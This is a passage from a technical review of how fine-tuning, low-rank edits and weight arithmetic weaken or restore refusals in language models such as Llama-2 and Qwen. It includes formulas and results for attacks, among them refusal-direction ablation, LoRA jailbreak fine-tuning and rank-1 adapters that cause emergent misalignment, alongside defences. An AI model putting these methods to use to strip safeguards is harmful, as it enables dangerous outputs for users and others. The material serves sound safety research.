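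These lengths also affect how to read the fine-tuning plots. On the matched scale, an update of length 0.071 puts the attacked model at α = 0.00000085, almost the same point as the aligned model. Nearly all of such a plot shows what would happen if the update continued in a straight line for hundreds or thousands of times its real length.

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of distance separately from that of direction. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty that grows with distance from the aligned weights. For comparison, they trained the same model without a penalty on 500 examples from SST-2, a harmless task of judging whether film reviews are positive. To measure safety, they gave the models 1,000 unseen harmful requests and used a moderation model to classify the replies. The harmful score is the percentage of replies classified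 as harmful.

| Harmful run with distance penalty | Distance from aligned weights | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 60 | 0.90 | 8 |
| Step 600 | 0.88 | 73 |

The harmless run moved more than 2 units. Between steps 60 and 600 of the harmful run, the model got slightly closer to its starting point but became far more dangerous. It must have moved sideways, at a nearly constant distance from the aligned weights, until it reached a direction in which refusals fail. Because of the penalty, this run tests what is possible within a small distance and doesn't measure how far an unrestrained attack would go. We also can't compare the 0.9 with Chen and colleagues' 0.071, because the models and training methods differ.

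A defence that limits only how far the weights move should therefore delay the loss of safety at best. Lu and colleagues tested Lisa, a defence that holds the weights near the aligned model, on four tasks in which a tenth of the training examples were harmful. The average harmful score was 52 with Lisa and 71 without any defence. Limits on the model's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes from a prompt, have the same problem. In a separate run that penalised changes in activations, the average drift stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59.

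### Why random samples miss steep directions

The arithmetic behind this comes from research on image classifiers. A tiny, carefully chosen change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, even though the classifier tolerates much larger random noise. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved how much larger random noise must be than the smallest chosen change to cross the boundary between classes when that boundary is flat. Their proof concerns images, but the same geometry applies to points in weight space.

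Suppose a model refuses as long as its safety margin is positive, and that a weight change Δ alters the margin in a straight-line fashion:

margin = s − g · Δ

The starting margin is s, and the vector g points in the direction that reduces it fastest. Moving straight along g uses up the margin at a distance r* = s/‖g‖. A random direction has only about 1/√d of its length along g, so the model has to move about √d times as far before it fails:

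random distance ≈ √d · r*

For seven billion weights, the factor is about 84,000, so a random basin radius of 251 would be compatible with a shortest route of only 0.003. An attack of length 0.071 can cross the boundary without following that route closely. It needs a cosine of 0.003/0.071, or about 0.04, with the route's direction g, which means that less than 0.2% of its squared length has to lie along g.

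Random sampling would never find such a direction. The probability that a random direction has a cosine of at least c with g shrinks roughly as e^(−dc²/2), which for c = 0.04 and seven billion dimensions is about one in e^5,600,000. Harmful training can therefore move the weights in one of the rare unsafe directions even though a test shows that over 90% of directions are safe, and the same would be true if the test showed 99.9999%.

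Treating the boundary as flat is a strong simplification. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example where the boundary is exactly flat, a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs. Its tolerance for random noise is at least 15 times its tolerance for a chosen change, even when noise may flip only 1% of cases. For curved boundaries and noise in a single random direction, the result from Fawzi and colleagues requires the curvature times the shortest distance to the boundary to stay below about 0.2/d. When d is seven billion, the boundary must be almost flat to meet this condition, and no one has shown that a language model's safety boundary does. The factor of 84,000 therefore explains how the gap can be so large, but it doesn't predict the size of the gap in a real model.

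### How training finds a steep direction

Each training step uses the gradient of the loss to find the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and the optimizer moves the weights roughly that way rather than in a random direction. In an attack, the loss is low when the model gives the harmful reply. The weight change that most rapidly makes that reply more likely also rapidly makes a refusal less likely.

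The start of a reply contributes most to this gradient. An aligned model usually refuses in its first few words, so it gives a very low probability to an opening that complies. The training signal for a token (a word or piece of a word) is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability for that token. A token with p = 0.01 therefore produces about ten times the signal of one with p = 0.9. Later tokens in a harmful reply are easier to predict because they follow words that already comply, so they contribute less.

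*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured this during an attack. The loss and the gradient norms were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, and after a few steps the model's predictions had changed most at those positions. Its ASR rose as follows:

| Gradient steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 1.5% | 22.4% | 76.4% | 87.9% |

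This kind of attack only has to change the first few words of the model's response, and the gradient is concentrated on those words. The attack doesn't have to teach the model anything about fraud or malware.

Harmful training can also leave the safe region in directions other than the gradient's. Lu and colleagues restricted an attack on Llama-3.1-8B to a random part of weight space by writing each matrix's update as ΔW = BAᵀ, where A and B are vectors, fixing A at random, and training only B. The harmful score exceeded 65 in all eight trials, each of which used a different random A. The eight updates were nearly perpendicular to one another, with absolute cosines below 0.01. Lu and colleagues conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in weight space, arguing that a random search would almost certainly have missed them if they were rare.

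That inference doesn't follow, because only half of the search was random. With such an update in every linear layer, the optimizer can still adjust about 1.4 million numbers. Fawzi and colleagues cover this case too. If an attacker can choose the best direction within a random m-dimensional subspace, the distance to a flat boundary is

√(d/m) · r*

With eight billion weights and m at 1.4 million, the factor is about 76, compared with about 90,000 for a single random direction. Each random subspace contains a small component of g, and training moves along it. All eight attempts could therefore succeed even if the model has only one steep direction.

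The small cosines don't show how many independent steep directions exist either. Lu and colleagues prove that two such updates are almost perpendicular for any nonzero values of B because the two random vectors A are. The updates would be just as perpendicular if the training data were harmless. The experiment does show that an attack can succeed without access to any particular steep direction. A defence that blocks a short list of directions will leave most of these subspaces open. Booster, which penalises movement along harmful gradients, fits this pattern. It reduced the average harmful score only from 71 to 62 in the same four-task test as Lisa.

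### Does pass/fail scoring create the flat floor?

Part of the contrast between noise and training could be an artefact of the scoring. Benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong, and safety tests score each reply as a refusal or compliance. But scores based on likelihood, the probability the model gives to a particular text, change smoothly as the weights move and show no flat floor.

A simplified case shows how both can be true. Suppose a model has only two ways to open its reply, a refusal with probability 99% and a compliant opening with probability 1%. The gap between their logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates probabilities, is ln 99, or about 4.6. As noise shrinks the gap, the probabilities change steadily, but a model that always picks the likelier opening gives the same reply until the gap closes:

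| Logit gap | Chance of the compliant opening | Reply when the model picks the likelier opening |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 1% | Refuses |
| 2.3 | 9% | Refuses |
| 1.15 | 24% | Refuses |
| 0 | 50% | Tie |

Chen and colleagues reply that the basin is a feature of what models generate, and that generated text is what counts when people use a model. They attribute the smooth curves in earlier work, including Peng and colleagues', to likelihood-based scores. This is wrong for the safety results, because Peng and colleagues scored generated replies by ASR, as did Bach and colleagues when they applied the method to Qwen. The explanation could apply at most to Peng and colleagues' exam results, where accuracy changed gradually.

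The reply defends the basin well as a description of behaviour with randomness turned off. It is weaker for ordinary use, where models often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. In the second row of the table, the model still scores perfectly on a deterministic test, but someone who asked ten times would get at least one compliant opening about 61% of the time, up from 10% at the start. ASR can stay flat while the margin shrinks, so a model halfway to the edge may be easier to attack than its ASR suggests.

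However, pass/fail scoring cannot explain why safety fails thousands of times closer to the aligned model in one direction than in another. The threshold could make gradual damage look sudden, but it would do so for both random and adversarial changes, because Chen and colleagues scored them in the same way.

### What the size of a basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that a wide random basin offers some protection against an attack, even though steep directions exist. Their theorem adapts randomized smoothing, a technique for guaranteeing that small changes to an image won't alter a classifier's output. They also use it to derive a guarantee against changes to a language model's input.

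The theorem concerns a smoothed model, which is the average over many noisy copies of the original. If J(θ) is a score between 0 and 1, the smoothed score is

G(θ) = E[ J(θ + ε) ], with each entry of ε drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation σ

A wide basin means that G stays high even when σ is large. In its sharpest form, the smoothing bound says that for any change Δ, however an attacker chose it,

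G(θ + Δ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(G(θ)) − ‖Δ‖/σ )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Moving the model also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the copies in the new cloud already counted toward the old score. In the worst case, all the bad weights lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to Δ, and calculating the score for that case gives the formula. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, the result depends only on the length of Δ, not on the number of weights.

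Take a smoothed model that is safe on 95% of requests, which makes Φ⁻¹(0.95) equal to 1.645. With σ = 0.01 and an update of length 0.01, the bound is Φ(1.645 − 1) = Φ(0.645), or 74%. The next table repeats the calculation for all three values of σ that appear in the paper:

| Length of update | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 74% | 91% |
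| 0.071 | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The last row gives the length of the attack Chen and colleagues measured, and they report a guaranteed radius of only 0.01. At the more plausible σ of 0.003, the bound gives no useful guarantee against that attack. A basin five times as wide, with σ = 0.015, would guarantee a safety score of 0.1%. To guarantee even 50%, the model would have to remain 95% safe under noise with σ of about 0.043, roughly twice the size of a typical weight.

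The guarantee also applies only to G, not to the model a developer releases. The theorem would still hold if an attacked model complied with every request while most of its noisy copies refused. To benefit from the guarantee directly, a developer would have to add fresh random noise to the weights after each user's fine-tuning and accept any effect on coding and other abilities.

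## The rank of the changes that remove safety

Lu and colleagues' rank-1 updates removed the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B, although its weight matrices have a full rank of a thousand or more. Results like this have led to three separate claims, which papers on safety often run together:

- A low-rank change is enough to remove safety.
- An attack that is free to change the weights in any direction produces a low-rank update.
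- Safety occupies only a few directions in the weights.

A small example shows that a low-rank change can be enough even when the other two claims are false. Suppose a layer's weight matrix is the 3×3 identity, and the model refuses only if all three outputs are at least 0.5. A harmful request gives the layer the input (1, 1, 1).

| Change to the matrix | Rank of the change | Output | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
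| None | 0 | (1, 1, 1) | Refuses |
| Set the first diagonal entry to 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | Complies |
| Set the second diagonal entry to 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | Complies |
| Multiply the whole matrix by 0.4 | 3 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | Complies |

A rank-1 change is enough to remove refusal in this layer. Shrinking the whole matrix also works, and that update has a rank and a stable rank of 3. Refusal breaks easily because it depends on all three directions, and an attacker has to disable only one of them.

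### Editing out refusals

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of Llama-2-7b-Chat that matter for refusals but not for ordinary replies. They ran the model on 420 harmful requests and recorded the inputs X that reached each weight matrix W as the model wrote its refusals. An SVD of the outputs WX orders the output directions by how much of the output lies along them. They then did the same with harmless instructions. Let Πₛ be the projection onto the leading directions for refusals, and Πᵤ the projection onto the leading directions for harmless replies. Wei and colleagues subtract from W the matrix

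ΔW = (I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W

The product Πₛ W keeps the part of the matrix W that writes to the refusal directions. Multiplying on the left by (I − Πᵤ) then removes the components along directions that the model also uses for harmless replies.

Changes with a rank below 100, or 2.5% of the full rank of 4,096, were enough to break the model's safety. In one setting, Wei and colleagues targeted the top 6 refusal directions while protecting the top 96 harmless ones. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 71% on plain harmful requests and reached 97% with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimised to defeat refusals. Average accuracy on six general tasks stayed at 58%. The paper's formula gives this change a rank of at most 6, although its stated search range would not include so few refusal directions.

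The step that protects harmless replies is essential. When Wei and colleagues skipped it and removed only the most important refusal direction, average accuracy fell to 38%. The six tasks offer two or four options per question, so guessing would score about 37.5%, and the edited model did essentially no better. The paper counts a model as usable if its accuracy is above 50%, which looks lenient because a model at that threshold has lost about two fifths of the original model's margin over guessing.

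Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, got down to rank 1 by starting from activations. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this is the "refusal direction" r̂. They then edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream, the running vector that all layers read from and add to:

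W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

For example, if r̂ = (1, 0) and W has rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), the edit sets the first row to zero and leaves the second alone. The change to W is always the column r̂ times the row r̂ᵀW, so it has rank 1. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, the edit changes 65 matrices, all with the same r̂.

The table gives the ASR in percent on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, after the edit:

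| Model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama-2's system prompt undoes most of the edit's effect, so the edited weights must still be able to produce safe replies by some other means. The edit had little effect on other abilities. In the largest model of each of five families, scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

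A low-rank edit can change the weights more than a fine-tuning attack does. If r̂ accounts for an average share of a 4,096-row matrix's squared norm, deleting it changes the matrix by 1/√4,096 of its norm, or about 1.6%. That is roughly six times the upper estimate of 0.25% for a five-step fine-tuning attack.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, ran the idea the other way to strengthen refusals. Their edit, rank-one safety injection (ROSI), is

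W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

where ŝ is the refusal direction, w̄ is the average of W's rows and α sets the strength. Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate on 550 harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, and its MMLU score fell by only half a point. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate of a set of jailbreak prompts fell from 90.7% to 36.7%, a large drop that still left over a third of the attacks working. The edit also has a weakness that follows from its formula. For an input x, the product w̄ᵀx is the mean of the entries of Wx, so the push toward refusal varies with that mean and reverses when the mean is negative. Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the push as consistent, which it can only be for inputs close to the average.

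### Low-rank training

LoRA attacks show that ordinary training can also find a low-rank change that removes safety, without first locating a refusal direction. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) tested the original and attacked models on their own set of 783 harmful requests. The original refused 744 and the attacked model refused 5, while MMLU accuracy went from 62% to 63%. They withheld their exact methods and did not state the rank, so the result shows that some low rank is enough but not how low it can be. Hossain and colleagues' LoRA attack on Qwen3-32B, a newer model, supports the same conclusion.

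Raising the rank seems to matter less than other training choices. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested LoRA attacks on a model with ordinary safety training. At the same learning rate, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 1.3% at rank 32 and 8.9% at rank 128. At rank 32 with a learning rate five times as high, the ASR rose to 67.5%. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that LoRA weakened safety more than full fine-tuning on the same data in LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text. The gap closed when the harmful examples were removed from the data. If removing safety required many directions per matrix, LoRA's limit on rank should have given LLaVA some protection.

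Rank-1 training can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice in one narrow field starts giving harmful answers in unrelated ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a 2025 set-up for this, training a single rank-1 adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions, whereas a model that has only lost its refusals may behave normally until a user asks for something harmful. The emergently misaligned model may still refuse harmful requests, so an ASR test could miss the problem.

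The rank-1 adapter in that set-up also combines low rank with large size. LoRA usually multiplies its update by α/r, where α is a chosen constant and r is the rank. The rank-1 adapter has α = 256, so its factor is 256, whereas the rank-32 adapter in the same study has a factor of 2. Since a rank-1 change can remove refusals, add them or make a model's advice harmful, the success of a rank-1 attack is stronger evidence that such models are easy to steer than of anything specific to safety.

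### Measuring rank against noise

None of these experiments measures the rank that training chooses when it has no limit. Such measurements exist for ordinary fine-tuning, and their results depend heavily on the method of counting. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained all the weights of two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. For a baseline, Altaf took the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise. The table compares the two for instruction training on Qwen, averaged over all attention and MLP matrices, with each measure given as a share of the maximum possible rank:

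| Measure | Definition | Update | Noise | Gap below noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% |
| Effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | Directions needed for 90% of the squared norm | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is direction i's share of the squared norm | 38.1% | 75.4% | 49% |
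| Stable rank | 1 / p₁, where p₁ is the largest share | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% |

The update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, so its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise even though its threshold count is close to that of noise. The top direction holds 4.2% of the squared norm, against 0.6% in noise, but most of the squared norm is in the tail.

The baseline is easy to calculate for other models. An m by n matrix of noise has a stable rank of about

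mn / (√m + √n)²

which is a quarter of the full rank if the matrix is square. A 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix therefore has a stable rank of about 1,024, and an update with a stable rank of 100, which sounds like a lot, is ten times more concentrated than noise.

A stable rank below that of noise is a weak test, however, because almost anything that comes out of training passes it. The pretrained Qwen weights have a stable rank of 17.8% of the maximum. Altaf also subtracted the published base weights of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, from its instruction-tuned version and found that the two checkpoints were unrelated, with a cosine of 0.00 between their weights. The instruction-tuned version had been trained from a different checkpoint. Yet the difference between the unrelated checkpoints had a stable rank of 7.7%, close to the 8.0% of the true update. Anyone who computes Δ_align from the wrong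 base model could therefore get a plausible spectrum and miss the error.

Altaf's comparison of training data is the part of the study most relevant to safety. Instruction data, Wikipedia articles and Python code gave Qwen updates with stable ranks of 9.7%, 9.3% and 9.4%. Wikipedia text with its words shuffled gave the most concentrated update, at 4.2%, which Altaf could not explain. The type of data made a clearer difference in SmolLM2, but the figure for instruction data was between those for Wikipedia and code.

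Preference training gave the same result. Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two replies, and then ran a control with the preferences swapped in a random half of the pairs. On new pairs, the first model preferred the better reply 65% of the time and the control did so 51% of the time, which is about chance. Their updates had stable ranks of 5.3% and 5.5%, and their top 16 directions overlapped about as much as those of two ordinary DPO runs with different seeds and data samples. A concentrated alignment difference therefore doesn't show that alignment itself is low-rank, because training on other data can produce the same shape, as can training that teaches no preference.

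The pattern held in thirteen pairs of released models of up to eight billion parameters, where stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise and the threshold count was between 91% and 99%. Rounding distorted some of these counts. Developers usually release weights in a 16-bit format that can erase very small changes, and in OLMo 2's reinforcement-learning stage, 52% of the update's entries were exactly zero. Only 3% of that update's directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. An attack update is also small, so 16-bit storage could hide much of its real spectrum.

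Comparing the rank of the weights before and after training reveals even less. Altaf tested a 2025 argument by Wu and colleagues that post-training must be superficial because it barely changes the weights' effective rank. In Qwen3-0.6B, post-training changed that rank by 0.13%. A random update of the same size changed it by 0.5% and cut the base model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The effective rank can therefore stay nearly constant whether an update produces a working assistant or ruins the model.

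It is less clear how much the weak tail matters. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) models an update as a low-rank signal plus noise, and repairs models by deleting the singular values that could be noise. *Watch the Weights* (2025) similarly assumes that the top singular vectors represent newly trained behaviour. In Altaf's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, deleting the weakest 1.1% of the update's squared norm had no measurable effect on mathematics, while deleting 59% lowered the score by 4.2 points. The strong directions evidently account for most of what this test measures, but much of what a stable-rank cutoff discards is still useful.

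### The rank of safety training and of attacks

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained all the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. The update's stable rank was about 40 to 100 in most layers, which they call high. They give no noise baseline, but by the formula above, noise would have a stable rank of about 1,280 in this model's square matrices and 1,980 in its largest ones, which is 13 to 50 times that of the update. The update's stable rank is 1% or 2% of the maximum, a smaller share than in all but two of Altaf's thirteen released updates.

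Even so, the training used far more directions than necessary. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got comparable safety from rank-1 LoRA in the MLP layers alone, with less damage to the model's reasoning. Their experiment adds refusals, whereas an attack removes them, but it is the clearest demonstration that the rank of a training update can differ greatly from the rank required. Similarly, *Behemoth* (2026) found that when editing facts in a small synthetic model, the effective rank of full fine-tuning was a poor guide to the LoRA rank required.

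A simplified linear model in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's paper suggests where the extra directions come from. The model starts with weights Θ_base, which perform a base task such as reasoning, and then trains on a safety task whose ideal weights are Θ_safe. Full fine-tuning ends at Θ_safe exactly, so the update is

Θ_safe − Θ_base

The rank of an update includes every direction of the base ability that training has erased. If safety needs one direction and reasoning uses a hundred, an update that erases both has a rank of at least 100, nearly all of it from damage to reasoning. Models forget much less than this in real fine-tuning, but side effects that do nothing to remove refusals could still give an attack update a high rank.

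No published study appears to have measured the rank of full-parameter attack updates. In the closest work, *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with LoRA to prefer harmful replies. The average ASR rose to 26.6%, compared with 11.2% for adapters trained on good replies. Paul used stable rank and other features to tell the adapters apart, but every adapter had a rank limit of 8, so the study can't show how many directions an unrestricted attack would use.

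Paul's results also seem to conflict with Altaf's. In Paul's experiment, a classifier given the features of each update perfectly separated adapters trained to prefer harmful replies from adapters trained to prefer unhelpful ones. But the two groups were trained on different prompts and replies, so the classifier may have recognised the data rather than the goal. When Altaf kept the data the same and randomly swapped the preferences as a control, the difference almost vanished. Paul's test set for this comparison also contained only five adapters.

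Attack updates may be concentrated in a few directions. For one training token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column times a row, which has rank 1, and the gradient for a batch is the sum over its tokens. In a fine-tuning attack, the first few tokens of each reply contribute most of the gradient. If the first five tokens of ten examples accounted for nearly all of it, the gradient would be close to a matrix of rank 50 or less. However, the Adam optimizer rescales each entry separately, which can spread the update over many more directions, so the rank of a real attack update has to be measured.

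### How many directions safety occupies

Arditi and colleagues' r̂ is a direction in activations, not in weights, although readers often take their result to mean that safety occupies one direction. A matrix can write along r̂ in response to any combination of its inputs, so the weight changes in Llama-2-7b-Chat that affect only what the 65 matrices write along r̂ form a space of about 515,000 dimensions, one for each input of each matrix. The rank-1 edit is one point in that space.

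Even in activations, one direction may not be enough to represent refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reference direction for refusing harmful requests with directions computed from other prompts. The direction for refusing harmful requests, recomputed from training prompts, had an average cosine of 0.70 with the reference, while the direction for refusing harmless requests had a cosine of only 0.39. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that r̂ may partly represent harmfulness rather than refusal, because their method contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones.

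In weight space, the effective rank of 6 in *LoX* (2025) is one estimate of the size of a safety subspace. Projection tests and the spectrum of the Fisher information matrix offer more direct evidence than the rank of any single edit. Wei and colleagues tried a simpler check on individual weights, since freezing ranks was impractical. They froze the weights that scored highest for safety and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on examples from Alpaca:

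| Share of weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | ASR after 50 | ASR after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Removing under 3% of the weights was enough to break safety, yet freezing two thirds of them barely reduced the loss of refusals after fine-tuning on 50 examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Another possible explanation is that refusal depends on many parts of the network at once, as in the three-output layer, so the unfrozen third still contains parts that training can disable.

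## Adding, subtracting and scaling the difference between base and aligned weights

Freezing or editing particular weights tests one part of a model at a time. Researchers can also treat all the weight changes from post-training as a single vector, Δ_align, and add different multiples of it to a model. This requires no further training, and several proposed defences against fine-tuning attacks rely on it.

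### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the general method. A task vector τ is a model's weights after training on some task minus its weights before. Anyone can then add it to a model θ with the same architecture, multiplied by a chosen factor λ:

θ_new = θ + λτ

If θ is the original starting point, λ = 1 gives the trained model and a negative λ moves the weights the opposite way.

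To test negative values, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model from OpenAI, on toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. They then ran a classifier on a thousand texts from each version and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text to check general fluency.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
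| Original minus the toxic vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Original plus a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

Subtracting the vector worked better than training on polite text, even though the vector came only from toxic text. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size.

This arithmetic is not guaranteed to work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Doubling a vector may not double its effect, and two vectors may interfere when added. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) calls the necessary condition weight disentanglement, meaning that separate directions in weight space control the model's behaviour on separate tasks. Some image models seem to come close to meeting this condition. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of vectors from eight image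 tasks, the combined models kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of separately trained ones. When they added all eight vectors, the combined model kept 91.2%.

### Scaling the alignment difference

The same operation applied to safety gives a line of models through the base and aligned weights:

θ(c) = θ_base + c · Δ_align

| Value of c | Resulting model | What its behaviour can show |
|---|---|---|
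| Below 0 | Beyond the base model, away from the aligned one | Whether the direction also weakens refusals in the base model |
| 0 | Base model | Nothing new |
| Between 0 and 1 | A mixture of the two | How much of the change refusals require |
| 1 | Aligned model | Nothing new |
| Above 1 | Beyond the aligned model | Whether the direction strengthens refusals past the point where training stopped |

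Subtracting all of Δ_align from an aligned model returns the base model by definition. If the base model complies with harmful requests, the subtraction removes safety whatever else the vector contains, so this result is not evidence that a fine-tuning attack takes the same path. If the base model already refuses almost everything, as Qwen3.5-9B's does, the subtraction would not remove safety. It is also not a useful attack because, as *LoX* points out, anyone who can compute Δ_align already has the unaligned model.

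Values between 0 and 1 are more informative. Peng and colleagues found a flat region near the chat end of this line for Llama-2, so the model can refuse plain harmful requests without the last part of Δ_align.

Values of c above 1 are the strongest test of the direction, because no training run produced those models. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) introduced ExPO, which continues the line from an earlier checkpoint through a later, better-aligned one. ExPO has one number to tune, and the paper reports that it improved released models of various sizes. But extrapolation scales everything in Δ_align, so if that difference also contains a chattier tone or a preference for long answers, setting c to 1.5 amplifies those too.

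### The change that safety training makes

To study safety training without this mixture, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small models of about three million parameters in separate stages. Each input combined two operations with a string of symbols, and some combinations counted as unsafe. In the first stage, the models learned to carry out the operations. In the second, they learned to output a "null" symbol for unsafe combinations, as a stand-in for refusing. Subtracting the weights after the first stage from those after the second gives a difference ΔW that contains only the changes from safety training.

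They examined a matrix W in the model's later layers and found two regularities. ΔW responds strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. It also writes mostly to output directions that W itself barely uses, which the paper describes as projecting unsafe inputs into the null space of the existing weights. (Strictly, this is the left null space, the set of output directions that W cannot reach from any input.)

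A two-dimensional example shows how this separates the inputs. Let W have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so only its first output can be nonzero. Let ΔW have rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

| Input | Output of W | Output of W + ΔW |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Unsafe, (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Before safety training, later layers receive the same output for the safe and unsafe inputs, so they cannot distinguish between them. Safety training changes the second output for the unsafe input but leaves the safe input's output unchanged. Later layers can use this difference to produce a refusal.

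Jain and colleagues' measurement for the null-space claim needs a baseline. They take the sine of the angle between each direction of ΔW and the space that W can reach, so a value of 1 means the direction is entirely outside that space. Their matrix maps 192 inputs to 768 outputs, so it cannot reach at least three quarters of the output dimensions, and a random direction would already score about √0.75, or 0.87. Further instruction training provides a more informative comparison. It changed the weights in directions much less aligned with the null space than safety training did.

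That comparison is not available for Llama-2. The difference between its chat and base versions also lies largely outside the column space of the base weights, but a random direction would score about 0.79 on this measure in a Llama-2-7B layer that expands 4,096 values to 11,008. Meta never released the model between instruction training and safety training, so the available difference mixes both stages, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge hinders the analysis.

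They then scaled ΔW in the small models, from 0 to 1.5 times its trained size. The result depended on the type of safety training. In models trained only to copy the preferred replies, jailbreak-style inputs had succeeded at least 88% of the time. Scaling ΔW beyond its trained size reduced this rate while preserving performance on safe inputs. Models trained with DPO, or with an unlearning method that also penalises unsafe replies, showed no such improvement, even though two of the three kinds of jailbreak had succeeded against them more than 92% of the time.

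One possible reason is that ΔW hardly responds to successful jailbreaks, as another of their measurements shows. Multiplying a response near zero by 1.5 leaves it near zero. But this doesn't explain why extrapolation helped the models trained on preferred replies.

When the whole of Δ_align was scaled over the same range in Llama-2-7B, the activations for safe and unsafe prompts moved further apart as c increased, including beyond 1. This is consistent with a stronger safety mechanism, but the test measured activations, not refusals.

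### Separating safety from helpfulness

Common alignment methods train a model to be helpful and harmless at the same time, so the base-to-aligned difference encodes both. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried to separate them by subtracting an unsafe version of the same aligned model. They made the unsafe version by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, and assumed that this would leave its helpfulness intact. Their safety vector is

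δ_safe = aligned weights − attacked weights = −Δ_attack

In other words, it is a fine-tuning attack with the sign reversed. Their method, RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic), adds half of this vector to models that benign fine-tuning has made less safe. They tested it on Llama-2 models fine-tuned on general instructions in three languages, on code and on mathematics. GPT-4 judged the replies to 550 harmful questions, and the table gives the average share of unsafe ones:

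| Model | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 33.6% | 22.2% |
| After adding half the safety vector | 13.2% | 4.7% |

The questions used to build the safety vector came from this same test set, but on a set with different categories, the method also cut the LoRA fine-tuned model's share of unsafe responses from 18.2% to 5.9%. Reversing one attack can therefore restore refusals weakened by different training.

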